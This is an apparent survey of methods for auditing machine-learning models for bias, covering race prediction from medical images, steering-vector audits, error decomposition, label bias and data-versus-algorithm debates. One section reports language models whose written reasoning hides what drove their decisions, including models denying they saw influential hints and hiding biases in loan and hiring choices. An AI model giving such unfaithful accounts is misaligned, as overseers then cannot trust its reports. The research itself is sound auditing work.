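In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) looked for a signal that nobody had planted. They trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task that radiologists generally believe is almost impossible. The networks' AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, was between 0.91 and 0.99 for X-rays and 0.81 for mammograms. For chest X-rays, it stayed above 0.9 on images from other hospitals.

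The researchers then tested possible cues, mostly by trying to predict race from the cue without the image. For bone density, they instead removed the cue from the image and tried again.

| Possible cue | Test | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | Predict race from the cue alone | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Recorded diseases | Predict race from the cue alone | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Breast density and age | Predict race from the cues alone | 0.61 |
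| Age, sex, disease and body build together | Predict race from the cues alone | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| Bone density | Remove it from chest X-rays | 0.94 to 0.96 |

Gichoya and colleagues also could not trace the networks' predictions of race to one part of the image. They divided chest X-rays into nine squares and found that removing any one of them made little difference. In most cases, a single square was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image. When they masked the areas that heat maps had highlighted, the AUROC fell but remained at 0.67 or above. The networks still predicted race well from some images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not identify them as X-rays.

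Gichoya and colleagues could not isolate any feature that explained the result, though they allow that several features together might explain part of it. A network trained on data with the same distribution of diseases in each group reached an AUROC of only 0.75, which suggests that disease could play a larger part than the table implies. This kind of search can succeed. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted race less accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, and that the predictions generalized poorly to other institutions. Its experiments suggest that those networks predicted race indirectly, through known differences between the groups of patients.

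A network's ability to predict race from images doesn't prove that a diagnostic model uses race. Gichoya and colleagues infer that diagnostic models do, because earlier studies had found racial disparities in diagnosis, but their own experiments didn't test this. A hospital can still measure the disparity by comparing error rates between groups, as they recommend. It probably can't remove the information about race from the images, since nobody knows where in the image that information is.

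### The reasons that language models give

The reasoning that a language model writes before answering may not show a tester what caused its decision. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Miles Turpin and colleagues, raised this doubt in 2023. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes early experiments in which researchers added text to a prompt to suggest a particular answer. The models' answers shifted towards that answer, but their written reasoning did not mention the suggestion. Later reasoning models sometimes wrote that they had not seen a hint that had demonstrably influenced their answer.

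Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such influences. They used résumés that Karvonen and Marks had assembled for their hiring experiments, along with invented loan and university applications. The method needs only black-box access:

1. Show 30 of the applications to a language model and ask it which concepts might affect a decision, such as gender, religion or formality of writing.
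2. For each concept, write two versions of each application, one that makes the concept prominent and one that removes it.
3. Send both versions to the model under test and record its decisions and its reasoning.
4. Take the pairs with different decisions and count how many went each way. If the concept has no effect, the two counts should be about equal, apart from chance.
5. Flag the concept if the imbalance is statistically significant and the model cited the concept as a reason in no more than 30% of those pairs.

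All seven models in the experment had at least one flagged concept. In the hiring task, five models favoured female candidates and five favoured candidates with Black-sounding names, by around 3 to 5 percentage points. They usually didn't give gender or race as a reason. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, approved loan applicants 3.7 points more often if they belonged to a minority religion, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applicants with identical finances, the model described the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern for one applicant and as outweighed by creditworthiness for the other.

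To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to apply certain biases and either hide or state them. The method found 34 of 40 hidden biases and correctly excluded all 40 stated ones. The main results are less certain, since about a third of the effects the method flagged had 95% confidence intervals that included zero. The researchers use "bias" for any systematic effect on decisions, including some that an employer could defend. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the view that reasoning is unfaithful whenever it leaves out a hint.

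Comparing outputs exposed effects that a fairness tester would have missed by reading the model's reasoning. Finding that religion changed a decision also partly explains that decision. But the method can only test concepts that someone has proposed or a model has generated.

### Changing a concept inside the model

A tester with white-box access can change a concept inside the model instead of in the text. At each layer, a language model represents its input as a long list of numbers, and researchers have found that some directions in this space correspond to concepts, such as the direction from masculine to feminine. A steering vector is a list of numbers that points in such a direction. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, used these vectors to test for bias. They first calculated a gender vector, v, from texts that reflect gender stereotypes.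 Then they removed explicit mentions of gender from each test input and changed the model's internal representation of it, h, as follows:

h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv

Here v̂ is v scaled to length 1, and ρ measures how far the representation already leans towards one gender. Subtracting ρv̂ moves the representation to a neutral point. The tester then varies λ from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine), runs the rest of the model's calculation each time and fits a straight line to the outputs. The slope measures the model's sensitivity to gender, and the model passes if the slope is close to zero.

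Cyberey and colleagues compared steering with two black-box tests. In one of their tasks, models had to rate 1,000 German loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. The first test changed the gender stated in the application, and the second left gender out and inserted a first name that is almost always male or almost always female. Negative scores mean that the model gave women fewer bad ratings than men.

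| Model | Stated gender | Steering | Strongly gendered names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.7 | −5.1 | −4.3 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.2 | −2.4 | −2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.3 | −1.2 | −0.9 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | 1.1 | −3.7 | −1.8 |

For the Llama model, the stated-gender test suggested almost no bias, while steering suggested a substantial bias. The steering score is a slope and the other scores are differences between groups, so their sizes are only roughly comparable. But the names test supports the steering result. In the names test, the finance model, Fin-Llama3, favoured women, although the stated-gender test had suggested that it favoured men.

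The names test also shows that the right inputs could reveal this bias without access to the model's internals. Steering was useful because it gave the researchers a reason to distrust the first test, where another black-box tester might have stopped. These findings are consistent with the result from Goyal and colleagues, whose auditor had a fixed definition of the two groups and only needed to estimate an average. Cyberey and colleagues were testing for dependence on a concept, and the result of that kind of test varies with how the tester expresses the concept in the text.

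Steering also has weaknesses. In a task about criminal convictions, a legal model called Saul-7B had a racial bias score of 19.7 with one steering vector and 4.6 with another, calculated from different texts. Both scores showed bias in the same direction, whereas two black-box tests gave opposite directions, but a regulator would still need to know which size to believe. Steering might also put a model into an internal state that no real application would produce, much as changing one attribute can create an impossible person. And it assumes that a single direction inside the model can represent the concept, which is not true of every concept.

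The result can show that a model's credit ratings depend on gender, but Cyberey and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fully identify which words in an application cause the ratings to change. It also doesn't identify the responsible neurons, which some fault-finding tools try to do.

### Comparison with human decision makers

Opaque models may still be easier to examine than the people they replace. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that discrimination should be easier to prove when an algorithm is involved. A manager accused of discrimination may lie about the reasons for a decision or not know them.

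Testing people is also laborious. *Testing discrimination in practice* describes a study in which Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman recruited 38 testers to bargain at about 150 car dealerships. The testers were of similar age and education, wore similar clothes and memorised a script. The dealers' final offers were about $1,100 higher for Black men than for white men. In another study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés that were identical except for the name, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more invitations to interview. Researchers still debate whether the employers were responding to race or to something else that the names suggested, such as social class. They can't send one employer a thousand variations of the same résumé to settle the question, as they could with a model.

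Kleinberg and colleagues accept that nobody can determine what an algorithm will do by reading its code, but they think an investigator doesn't need to. The investigator can change one characteristic of an applicant and run the model again, and can also examine the choices people made in building it. Suppose a police department trains a model to rank job applicants by how many arrests they are likely to make. The department's decision to predict arrests rather than good relations with the community is on record, and a court can ask the department to justify it. An outside expert can also train a model on the same data. If the expert's model predicts much better than the department's, the department may have tampered with its own.

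This argument depends on conditions that often don't hold. Kleinberg and colleagues call for rules that require organisations to store every component of an algorithm, including the training data, and make it all available for examination and experiment. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect. Their analysis is also about models trained to predict a particular outcome. An employer that screens résumés with a general-purpose language model may have no access to the training data and never chose an outcome for the model to predict. It can still experiment with the inputs, but it has fewer recorded choices to examine.

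They also recognise that even full access to a model has limits. If race, neighbourhood and school are closely related, the model may use any of them to predict an outcome, so its use of one doesn't show which of them affects that outcome. Their comparison of algorithms with human decision makers is persuasive, particularly on how much easier it is to experiment on algorithms, but it doesn't show that testing an algorithm for fairness is as easy as testing it for accuracy.

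### Which tasks opacity obstructs

A tester with enough genuine outputs and reliable group labels can measure a gap between known groups without understanding the model. Opacity is a greater obstacle to testing whether the model depends on a protected attribute such as gender, because a tester who can't see how the model represents that attribute may choose inputs that miss the effect.

Predicting whether a gap will persist is harder. A model might learn to treat a hospital's tag as a sign of arthritis but show no gap at that hospital. If a second hospital puts the tag on every X-ray from a clinic that mostly serves group B, the model will give many healthy people in group B a false diagnosis. Only a tester who knew about the tag could have predicted this. Testing at the second hospital would reveal the problem even if no one could explain it, so more data can partly make up for opacity.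 The model's overall accuracy would fall there too.

Opacity is the most serious obstacle to explaining a gap. Testers can use outputs to confirm or rule out a cause they already suspect, but heat maps, stated reasons and steering vectors have all produced incomplete or misleading evidence about causes. Opacity also makes it hard to explain a model's mistakes in accuracy tests, but developers can more often do without an explanation there.

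## Theory of whether bias comes from the data or the algorithm

A developer who understood every weight in a model might still not know why it makes more errors for one group. Researchers have tried to define the causes of this gap in error rates precisely enough to measure them, so that they can choose between the possible remedies.

### Noise, misfit and variance

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divided each group's error rate into three parts. They adapted a decomposition that Pedro Domingos had published in 2000 for prediction errors in general. It compares three predictions for a person with recorded inputs x:

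- The best prediction, y\*(x), is the more common outcome among people with those inputs.
- The actual prediction, ŷ_D(x), comes from a model trained on one dataset, D.
- The main prediction, ỹ(x), is the answer most models would give if the developers drew many training datasets of the same size and trained a model on each.

If Y is the person's outcome, the three parts of the error are:

| Part | Definition | What it means | Remedy |
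|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | N(x) = P(Y ≠ y\*(x)) | People with the same inputs have different outcomes | Record new variables |
| Model misfit | B(x) = 1 if ỹ(x) ≠ y\*(x), otherwise 0 | This type of model tends towards the wrong answer | Use a different type of model |
| Variance | V(x) = P(ŷ_D(x) ≠ ỹ(x)) | The answer depends on which cases were in the training data | Collect more training cases |

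The letter B stands for "bias", the statisticians' name for misfit. Averaging each part over the members of a group gives the group's expected error rate, and the fairness gap is the sum of the differences:

error rate of group A = N_A + B_A + V_A

gap = |(N_A − N_B) + (B_A − B_B) + (V_A − V_B)|

Differences in noise and variance between groups can cancel. If group A has 5 points more noise and group B has 5 points more variance, a test finds no gap in error rates. Collecting more training data would then reduce group B's errors and open a gap.

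When each prediction is either right or wrong, the averages of noise and variance have to be weighted. Variance counts negatively wherever the main prediction is wrong, because a model that disagrees with the majority is right there. Noise is weighted by 2P(ŷ_D(x) = y\*(x)) − 1, so it counts in full only where every trained model gives the best prediction. The noise term therefore depends partly on the model, even though the noise itself doesn't.

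*Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (2019), a medical review, divides algorithmic unfairness into the same three parts and attributes variance to inadequate data from minorities. Additional data does not have to be labelled. In *Fairness Constraints in Semi-supervised Learning*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) added unlabelled cases to the training data and used the algorithm to fill in the missing labels. They reported a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than with labelled cases alone, although the filled-in labels introduce some noise.

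### Three banks with the same error rates

Suppose three banks each test a model on 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. Each model is wrong about 200 people in group A and 300 in group B, and each bank's errors have a single cause.

The first bank's problem is noise. The bank records what applicants earned last month but not how much their pay varies. Among group A applicants with identical records, 80% have one outcome and 20% have the other. In group B, where more people have irregular work, the split is 70 to 30. The model always predicts the more common outcome, which is the best any model can do with these inputs.

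The second bank's problem is misfit. Income and region together determine exactly whether its applicants repay, and people in the countryside can repay on lower incomes than people in the city. But the model can apply only one income threshold, so it refuses some rural applicants who would repay and approves some urban ones who would default. More people in group B have incomes for which the single threshold gives the wrong answer. Any large training dataset would produce the same threshold.

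The third bank's problem is variance. The inputs again determine the outcomes exactly, and the model is flexible enough to fit the pattern, but the bank had too few training cases, especially from group B. If the bank trained many models, each on a fresh sample, 20% of them would be wrong about any given person in group A and 30% about any given person in group B. A majority vote of the models would be right about everyone.

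| | Noise (A, B) | Misfit (A, B) | Variance (A, B) | Error rate (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bank | 20%, 30% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 20%, 30% |
| Second bank | 0%, 0% | 20%, 30% | 0%, 0% | 20%, 30% |
| Third bank | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 20%, 30% | 20%, 30% |

Ten times as many training cases would help the third bank and have no effect on the other two. New variables would help the first bank but could hurt the third, since a model with more inputs generally needs more training cases.

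Comparing predictions with outcomes can't distinguish the three banks, because even their confusion tables could be identical. A tester who also studied the inputs might learn a little more, since applicants with identical records but different outcomes would reveal noise. With a hundred inputs, though, hardly any two applicants have identical records. Querying the second bank's model could show that it ignores region, but not whether a different training dataset would have produced a model that used region.

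### Why the parts are hard to estimate

To estimate variance, the bank has to train the model repeatedly on different parts of its data or on bootstrap samples, and count how often each person's prediction changes. An outside auditor with black-box access to one finished model can't do this. The definition also assumes that the same data always produce the same model. Ganesh and colleagues found that the random order of the training cases can also change the gap, so the bank would have to vary the order too.

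Noise is harder to estimate because each applicant has only one outcome. When the model is wrong about someone, the bank can't tell whether a better model would have been right or whether this person behaved unlike others with the same record. Irene Chen and colleagues cite a theoretical result that estimates of noise aren't guaranteed to converge on the true value without further assumptions about the data. One such assumption is that people with similar records have similar chances of each outcome. A tester can then compare each person with the five most similar people and treat disagreement among their outcomes as evidence of noise.

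The answer depends heavily on the assumption. For the income task in the Adult census data, three methods gave these bounds on the error that noise makes unavoidable:

| Method | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | At most 29% | At most 13% |
| Nearest neighbours | 10% to 19% | 4% to 7% |
| Bhattacharyya distance | 0.1% to 4.0% | 0.1% to 2.7% |

All three methods suggest more noise for men, which fits every model's higher overall error rate for men. But the upper bounds for the two sexes differ by 16 points with one method and by about 1 point with another. The measured gap in error rates was 8.5 points, so noise might explain all of it or very little.

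Misfit is estimated by subtracting noise and variance from the total error, so any uncertainty about the noise makes the misfit estimate uncertain too. Comparing two models is easier because the noise in people's outcomes is the same for both and cancels when one model's error is subtracted from the other's. It cancels exactly for squared error but only approximately for right-or-wrong predictions, because noise can be weighted differently in each model's error.

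### What more training data changed

A developer can avoid some of these problems by training on datasets of increasing size and plotting each group's error rate. Irene Chen and colleagues fitted a curve to each group's results:

error rate with n training cases = αn^(−β) + δ

The first term shrinks as n grows. The second, δ, is the error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind, and it combines noise with any remaining misfit.

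They first applied this to the Adult data, using a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. It missed 45% of the women who earned more than $50,000 and 39% of the men. Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 10,000 cases, with no fairness constraint on the model, cut the gap in false negative rates by 40%, averaged over 50 random splits. On a single split, however, the margin of error for women was more than 6 points, so the original difference between women and men might have been chance.

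The curves also suggested that even with unlimited data, the gap in false negative rates would be about 4 percentage points and the gap in false positive rates about 8. To find out where new variables might help, the researchers looked for groups of people with especially large gaps in error rates. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. In all other occupations, it missed 54% of high-earning women and 46% of high-earning men. The researchers suggested that dividing managerial jobs into finer categories might reduce the difference.

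The second task in "Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?" was to predict which intensive care patients would die in hospital, using clinical notes on 25,879 adults in Boston. White patients made up 71% of the data but did not have the lowest error rate, so a group's share of the data could not fully explain the differences in error. Black and Hispanic patients had similar death rates (10.9% and 10.3%) but very different error rates. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 0.12 for Hispanic patients to 0.30 for those recorded as "Other". The learning curve for cancer patients suggested that more data would not reduce these errors, so the paper recommended adding laboratory results and more detailed medical histories.

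That recommendation depends on the remaining error being noise, but a model that fits the data poorly would also produce a flat learning curve. The model was a logistic regression on word frequencies, and a more flexible one might have predicted better from the same notes. Chance may also account for part of the range, since the dataset had only 832 Hispanic patients, few of whom can have had cancer.

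In a third task, predicting ratings from the text of book reviews, the bias appeared to come from a shortage of data. Only 18% of the 13,244 reviews were of books by women, and the average squared error was 0.358 for those and 0.224 for books by men. The fitted curves levelled off at almost the same error for both groups, and adding reviews of women's books reduced the gap much more than adding reviews of books by both men and women. The developers could therefore expect more data to close the gap without a new model or new variables.

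### When the labels are wrong

Irene Chen and colleagues set aside bias in the labels, so their decomposition assumes that the recorded outcome is the one that matters. But many labels are stand-ins. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, describe three ways in which a stand-in can fail:

- It can be too simple. A college that defines a successful student by grades ignores other signs of success, which may be more common in some groups.
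- The method of measurement can differ between groups. If a factory watches one group of workers more closely, it will record more mistakes by that group.
- The accuracy of measurement can differ. Doctors diagnose some conditions less reliably in women or in ethnic minorities, so "diagnosed with the condition" isn't the same as "has the condition".

*In medicine, how do we machine learn anything real?* (Ghassemi and Nsoesie, 2022) argues that machine learning has traditionally treated data and labels as objective truths, and that this is unsafe in medicine because of the field's history of discrimination. Even an accurate label can be the wrong one to use. For example, the US health-care algorithm studied by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues used patients' costs as a measure of their need for care.

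A hypothetical example shows how a biased model can pass a fairness test. A hospital has 1,000 patients in each of two groups, A and B, and 200 in each group have a disease. Its doctors diagnosed all 200 in group A but only 120 in group B, because they overlooked certain symptoms in group B. One model learns to copy the doctors' diagnoses exactly, and another correctly identifies everyone who is ill.

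| Error rate in group B | Measured against the records | Measured against actual illness |
|---|---|---|
| Model that copies the doctors | 0% | 8% |
| Model that finds every ill patient | 8% | 0% |

Both models make no errors in group A, whichever standard the hospital uses. The copying model passes the test with perfect accuracy and no gap between the groups, although it misses 40% of the ill patients in group B. The correct model fails because the test counts 80 of its correct diagnoses as false alarms. Holding out test cases doesn't help, since their labels came from the same doctors. Noise, misfit and variance are all zero for the copying model because they are measured against the biased records, which it reproduces exactly.

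A test for demographic parity would show that the copying model marks 20% of group A and 12% of group B as ill. But the hospital couldn't tell from those figures whether group B was healthier or doctors had missed cases in that group. It would need other evidence, such as a laboratory test given to a random sample of each group.

The faulty labels also distort accuracy, but by less. The copying model's measured accuracy is 100% and its true accuracy is 96%, an error of 4 points, while the hidden gap between the groups is 8 points. If group B made up only a tenth of the patients, the error in accuracy would fall to 0.8 points, but the hidden gap would still be 8.

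Random labeling mistakes have the opposite pattern, distorting measured accuracy more than the measured gap between groups. Suppose the true error rates are 4% and 14%, and 5% of the labels in each group are wrong, independently of the model's own errors. The measured error rates would be 8.6% and 17.6%, so the gap would shrink only from 10 points to 9. If group B made up a tenth of the sample, measured accuracy would fall from 95% to 90.5%. Label errors are therefore a special problem for fairness tests only when they differ between groups. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) makes a similar distinction for training. With enough data, a model learns the same parameters from measurements with purely random error as it would from correct ones, but not when the error differs between groups.

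They illustrate the practical consequence with two imaginary colleagues. In the 2021 version, a medical researcher finds that a model misses more heart attacks in women, adds more women's records and sees the model improve. A co-worker's hiring model rates women as less suitable, so the co-worker adds more women to the data, but nothing changes. The hiring labels were ratings by people who had judged women less favourably, and the new records had the same kind of ratings.

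### The dispute over data and algorithms

In June 2020, a tool for sharpening blurred photographs turned a recognisable picture of Barack Obama into one of a white man. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022) recounts how Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, responded that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He explained that the tool had learned from photographs of mostly white people, and that the same system trained on photographs from Senegal would make everyone look African. Many AI researchers share the view that bias comes from the data. *On the Cause of Unfairness* (Yao and Liu, 2023) calls training data the major source of unfairness, but adds that the exact source is hard to identify within the process of building a model.

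Sara Hooker disputed the data view in the 2021 essay *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"*, arguing that some model design choices amplify bias in the data more than others. Correcting the data also takes a lot of work, because developers have to know in advance which sensitive characteristics are responsible for the bias, and they need complete labels for protected attributes and all their proxies. Changing the model's design may take less. *On the relationship between research parasites and fairness in machine learning* (2021) adds that developers often cannot obtain a perfectly balanced dataset, since records about people reflect existing inequalities.

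The clearest evidence for Hooker's position comes from experiments that change the training method and keep the data the same. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, trained neural networks with a method that limits how much a model can reveal about any one training case. The method reduced accuracy for everyone, but much more for under-represented groups. A model that classified faces by gender, for example, became much less accurate for black faces than for white ones. The data were still part of the cause, because the groups that lost the most accuracy had few training cases. A developer may be able to avoid the disparity by choosing the network's architecture specifically for private training.

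Stinson defends the stronger claim that an algorithm itself can be biased when used for a particular task. In 2020, Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order. The boards had not hired enough teachers, so pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons. The list of names contained no mistakes, and changing the data would have meant changing people's surnames. The example shows that a neutral rule can discriminate when it distributes something scarce. It is weaker evidence about machine learning, because the alphabetical rule was not learned from data.

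Suresh and Guttag replace the choice between data and algorithm with seven sources of harm, which arise at different stages of building and using a system:

| Source | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | Accurate data reflect an unjust world | Models of word meaning learn to associate "nurse" with women |
| Representation bias | The data include too few cases from some groups | About 45% of ImageNet's photographs came from the United States, and 1% from China |
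| Measurement bias | Inputs or labels are poor stand-ins | Arrests stand in for crimes, although police watch some communities more closely |
| Aggregation bias | One model serves groups that need different ones | A general language tool misreads the local slang of young people in Chicago |
| Learning bias | The training method widens differences | Private training reduces the influence of rare cases |
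| Evaluation bias | The test data do not match the users | Dark-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of two common face benchmarks |
| Deployment bias | People use the system for something else | Judges use a prediction of reoffending to decide the length of a sentence |

Measurement bias includes the label bias in the hospital example. Representation bias mostly produces variance, while aggregation bias produces misfit. Evaluation bias and deployment bias lie outside the trained model, so decomposing the model's errors on a test set can't reveal them. Suresh and Guttag say that their categories overlap and can influence each other. For example, better representation of a group can prevent harm from a training method that neglects rare cases.

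When causes interact, there may be no single correct way to divide the blame. Suppose a bank's group B is rare in the training data and follows a different repayment pattern from group A. A simple model can fit only one pattern, and it fits group A's. The bank could balance the data, which forces the simple model to compromise, or it could switch to a flexible model that fits both patterns. These are the resulting gaps in error rates, with invented numbers:

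| | Unbalanced data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 10 points | 2 points |
| Flexible model | 2 points | 0 points |

If the bank balances the data first, that step removes 8 points and the new model removes 2. If it changes the model first, the new model removes 8 points and balancing the data removes 2. The bank could average the two orders and attribute 5 points to each step, but that would be an accounting convention. Similarly, LeCun could be right that different training photographs would have changed the sharpened picture of Obama, even if a different method trained on the same photographs would also have changed it.

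The commentary *Getting Beyond Minimizing Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, published by Tech Policy Press, discusses whether the fault in Amazon's recruitment algorithm lay in the training data, the choice of that kind of algorithm, the position of women in the technology industry or the belief that an algorithm can be fair. It concludes that people who try to locate such a problem are creating it through how they choose to understand the failure.

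This claim is too strong for a developer who has to decide what to change. The bank in the table can find out how much its gap would shrink if it balanced the data and kept the simple model, even though it can't say how much of the gap "comes from" the data. The hiring model's developer could find out that more ratings of the same kind do not help. These questions have definite answers, but the answers don't determine a single way to divide the blame between data and algorithm. Even a single division would not settle who was responsible, which Stinson treats as a separate question because a fault in a dataset doesn't show whether the people who collected it were careless.

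The same interactions affect overall accuracy, but a developer trying to improve accuracy can keep whichever change removes the most errors. Someone trying to close a gap between groups must also check how it closed. For example, balancing the data reduced the bank's gap partly by making the simple model fit group A less well.

### Correcting outputs without knowing the cause

A bank may not need to find the cause of a gap between groups to close it. Most classifiers produce a score, and the bank approves applicants whose scores are above a threshold. It can set a separate threshold for each group so that, for example, the true positive rates match. This requires only scores, outcomes and group labels. If the bank is refusing too many good borrowers in group B, lowering that group's threshold gives more of them loans without changing decisions for group A, although the bank will also approve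 more defaulters. A regulator who wants the refusals to stop might reasonably prefer this to a long investigation.

The correction is less attractive when the aim is to equalise overall error rates. Irene Chen and colleagues proved that if noise differs between groups, a model can have an expected gap of zero only if it has more information or makes worse predictions than the best possible ones. The first bank's model, with error rates of 20% for group A and 30% for group B, already makes the best predictions its inputs allow. To close the gap without new variables, the bank would have to raise group A's error rate to 30%, with no benefit to group B. It could reverse one in six of group A's decisions at random, which would make about 133 right decisions wrong and 33 wrong decisions right for every 1,000 applicants in that group.

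The same correction would close the measured gap equally well at the third bank. But that bank could have reduced the errors in both groups by collecting more training data, and it wouldn't know this without investigating the cause of the gap. Irene Chen and colleagues call randomised corrections unjustifiable in clinical tasks such as scoring how ill a patient is. They also cite a finding by Blake Woodworth and colleagues that correcting a finished model can leave it less accurate than other classifiers that are equally fair.

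Group-specific thresholds also require the bank to know each applicant's group when it makes the decision, and the law may forbid it to use that information. Suresh and Guttag cite hiring as an area where it is illegal to factor gender or ethnicity into decisions. A correction may also fail in a new setting. The adjustment that Schrouff and colleagues made for age in one set of intensive care units left a larger gap in another set than the original model had. Black and colleagues (2023) report that fairness methods often have little practical effect and can widen the disparities they are meant to reduce. A common explanation, they note, is that developers intervene at only a few points in the process.

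A developer can also try a remedy without knowing where the bias comes from, then retrain the model and see whether the gap shrinks. This is much easier when the remedy is a new type of model than when it is years of new medical records. The developer also needs labels that can show whether the remedy worked. At the invented hospital, the model that copies the doctors has no measured gap, while the model that finds every ill patient has a gap of 8 points. The hospital could close that gap by training the model to miss the same 80 people the doctors missed.

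## Experiments that try to locate the source of bias

A bank can't work out what caused a gap from predictions and outcomes alone, so researchers have tried to find the part of the data, training or model that produces it, which is called localisation. They change one thing, such as some training records, a step in the program or a neuron in the finished network, and see whether the gap changes. In most of these experiments nobody knew the true cause beforehand, so the researchers could confirm that a change had reduced the gap but not that they had found its source.

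### Removing training records

Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, built a tool called Gopher that looks for the training records behind a gap. They define a root cause as any set of training records whose removal, followed by retraining, shrinks the gap without reversing it. The set's responsibility is the share of the gap that disappears:

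responsibility = (original gap − gap after removal) / original gap

If removing some records cut a bank's gap from 10 points to 6, their responsibility would be 0.4. There are far too many possible sets to try, so Gopher considers only those that a short description can pick out:

1. List single conditions, such as "aged 45 or over", and combine them into longer descriptions. Ignore any that fit less than a chosen share of the records, such as 5%.
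2. Estimate how the gap would change without each set. Gopher does this without retraining, by using influence functions, which calculate from the model's gradients how its parameters would shift.
3. Rank the sets, favouring those that remove a lot of the gap with few records, and drop any that largely repeat a higher-ranked set.

Pradhan and colleagues then retrained the model without the top sets to measure the actual change. On the German Credit data, which describe 1,000 bank customers, a simple model favoured older people. Women aged 45 or over made up 5% of the training records, and removing them cut the demographic parity gap by 55.2%. Removing men aged 45 or over who had duly repaid all their credit (6.25% of the records) cut it by 35.8%.

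Most of the older people in these sets were labeled as good credit risks. Removing their records weakens the link between age and good credit, which would narrow the gap whether the labels were right or wrong. Pradhan and colleagues therefore say only that such records may contain errors and need attention. They also found that a developer could alter the records instead of removing them. Changing the older women into younger men cut the gap by 42%, although this did not correct the data.

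The Adult census data have a documented fault that Gopher could have found. For married people, the income field gives household income, and the data include more married men than married women. Removing everyone who was married, about 47% of the records, almost eliminated the gap. But Gopher's ranking penalises large sets, so this set was not in the top three for a small neural network. Removing any one of the top three sets reduced the gap by 12% or less.

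Without the penalty, the best "root cause" would be the entire dataset, because a model trained on nothing guesses at random and treats every group alike.

Developers have tools that find the kinds of cases on which a model is least accurate. Pradhan and colleagues explain that these tools don't transfer directly to fairness, because bias, unlike errors, doesn't add up across groups. If a model makes 20 errors on rural applicants and 30 on urban ones, it makes 50 in total. But the overall gap between men and women is not the sum of the gaps within each group. In the Berkeley admissions figures, for example, the departments' results differed in direction from the overall result.

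### Altering training records one at a time

Yao and Liu asked how a model's unfairness would change if a person in the training data had belonged to another group, had a different label or had different features. They estimate the answer for one record as follows:

influence ≈ −∇F · H⁻¹(∇ℓ(z) − ∇ℓ(z′))

Here z is the original record and z′ is the altered one. The gradients ∇ℓ describe how each record shifts the model's parameters during training, and H describes how strongly the rest of the data limit that shift. ∇F describes how the fairness gap changes when the parameters change. A positive result means the alteration would narrow the gap.

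Changing a person's group is harder than changing their label, because other details may have to change too. A woman's loan application might have looked different in other ways if she had been a man. Yao and Liu train a generative network to convert one group's profiles into plausible profiles from the other, then use the original model to supply the new labels. This makes the estimate partly circular, because that model's unfairness is what they want to explain. They say that their "counterfactual" records are empirical approximations and that the work is not causal inference.

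The method often recommends moving records from the majority group to the minority group, which amounts to balancing the data. That may be good advice, but because the method alters only training records, it cannot identify any other cause of bias.

### Rebalancing the data or changing the settings

*Bias in Machine Learning Software* (Chakraborty, Majumder and Menzies, 2021) proposes unbalanced data and biased labels as the two root causes of bias. In the Adult data, 86% of the people with high incomes are men, compared with 60% of the people with low incomes. The paper's remedy, Fair-SMOTE, creates artificial records until there are equal numbers of high-earning men, high-earning women, low-earning men and low-earning women. It then trains a simple model, switches the sex listed in each record and deletes the records for which the prediction changes.

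Chakraborty and colleagues regard those deleted records as having biased labels. In the original Adult data, 11% of records failed this check for sex. But the check uses only the model's prediction, not the label. A woman's recorded income can be accurate even if the model would have predicted a different one for a man, so a failure shows that the model responds to sex for records like that one, not that the record's label is wrong.

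They compared Fair-SMOTE with other remedies, all tested on unaltered data. One was Fairway, an earlier system that they describe as a search through the learning algorithm's settings. These are the results for sex in the Adult data, using logistic regression:

| Change | Accuracy | True positive rate | Gap in true positive rates | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 42% | 24 points | 21 points |
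| Balance high and low incomes, ignoring sex (SMOTE) | 70% | 70% | 37 points | 33 points |
| Transform the training data (Optimized Pre-processing) | 76% | 41% | 3 points | 4 points |
| Search the algorithm's settings (Fairway) | 72% | 25% | 3 points | 1 point |
| Balance incomes and sexes, delete suspect records (Fair-SMOTE) | 73% | 71% | 2 points | 3 points |

Three different changes nearly eliminated the same gaps. A developer might have blamed the settings after trying only Fairway, or the data after trying only Fair-SMOTE. "Unbalanced data" is also too vague a diagnosis, because balancing the data by income but not by sex widened both gaps.

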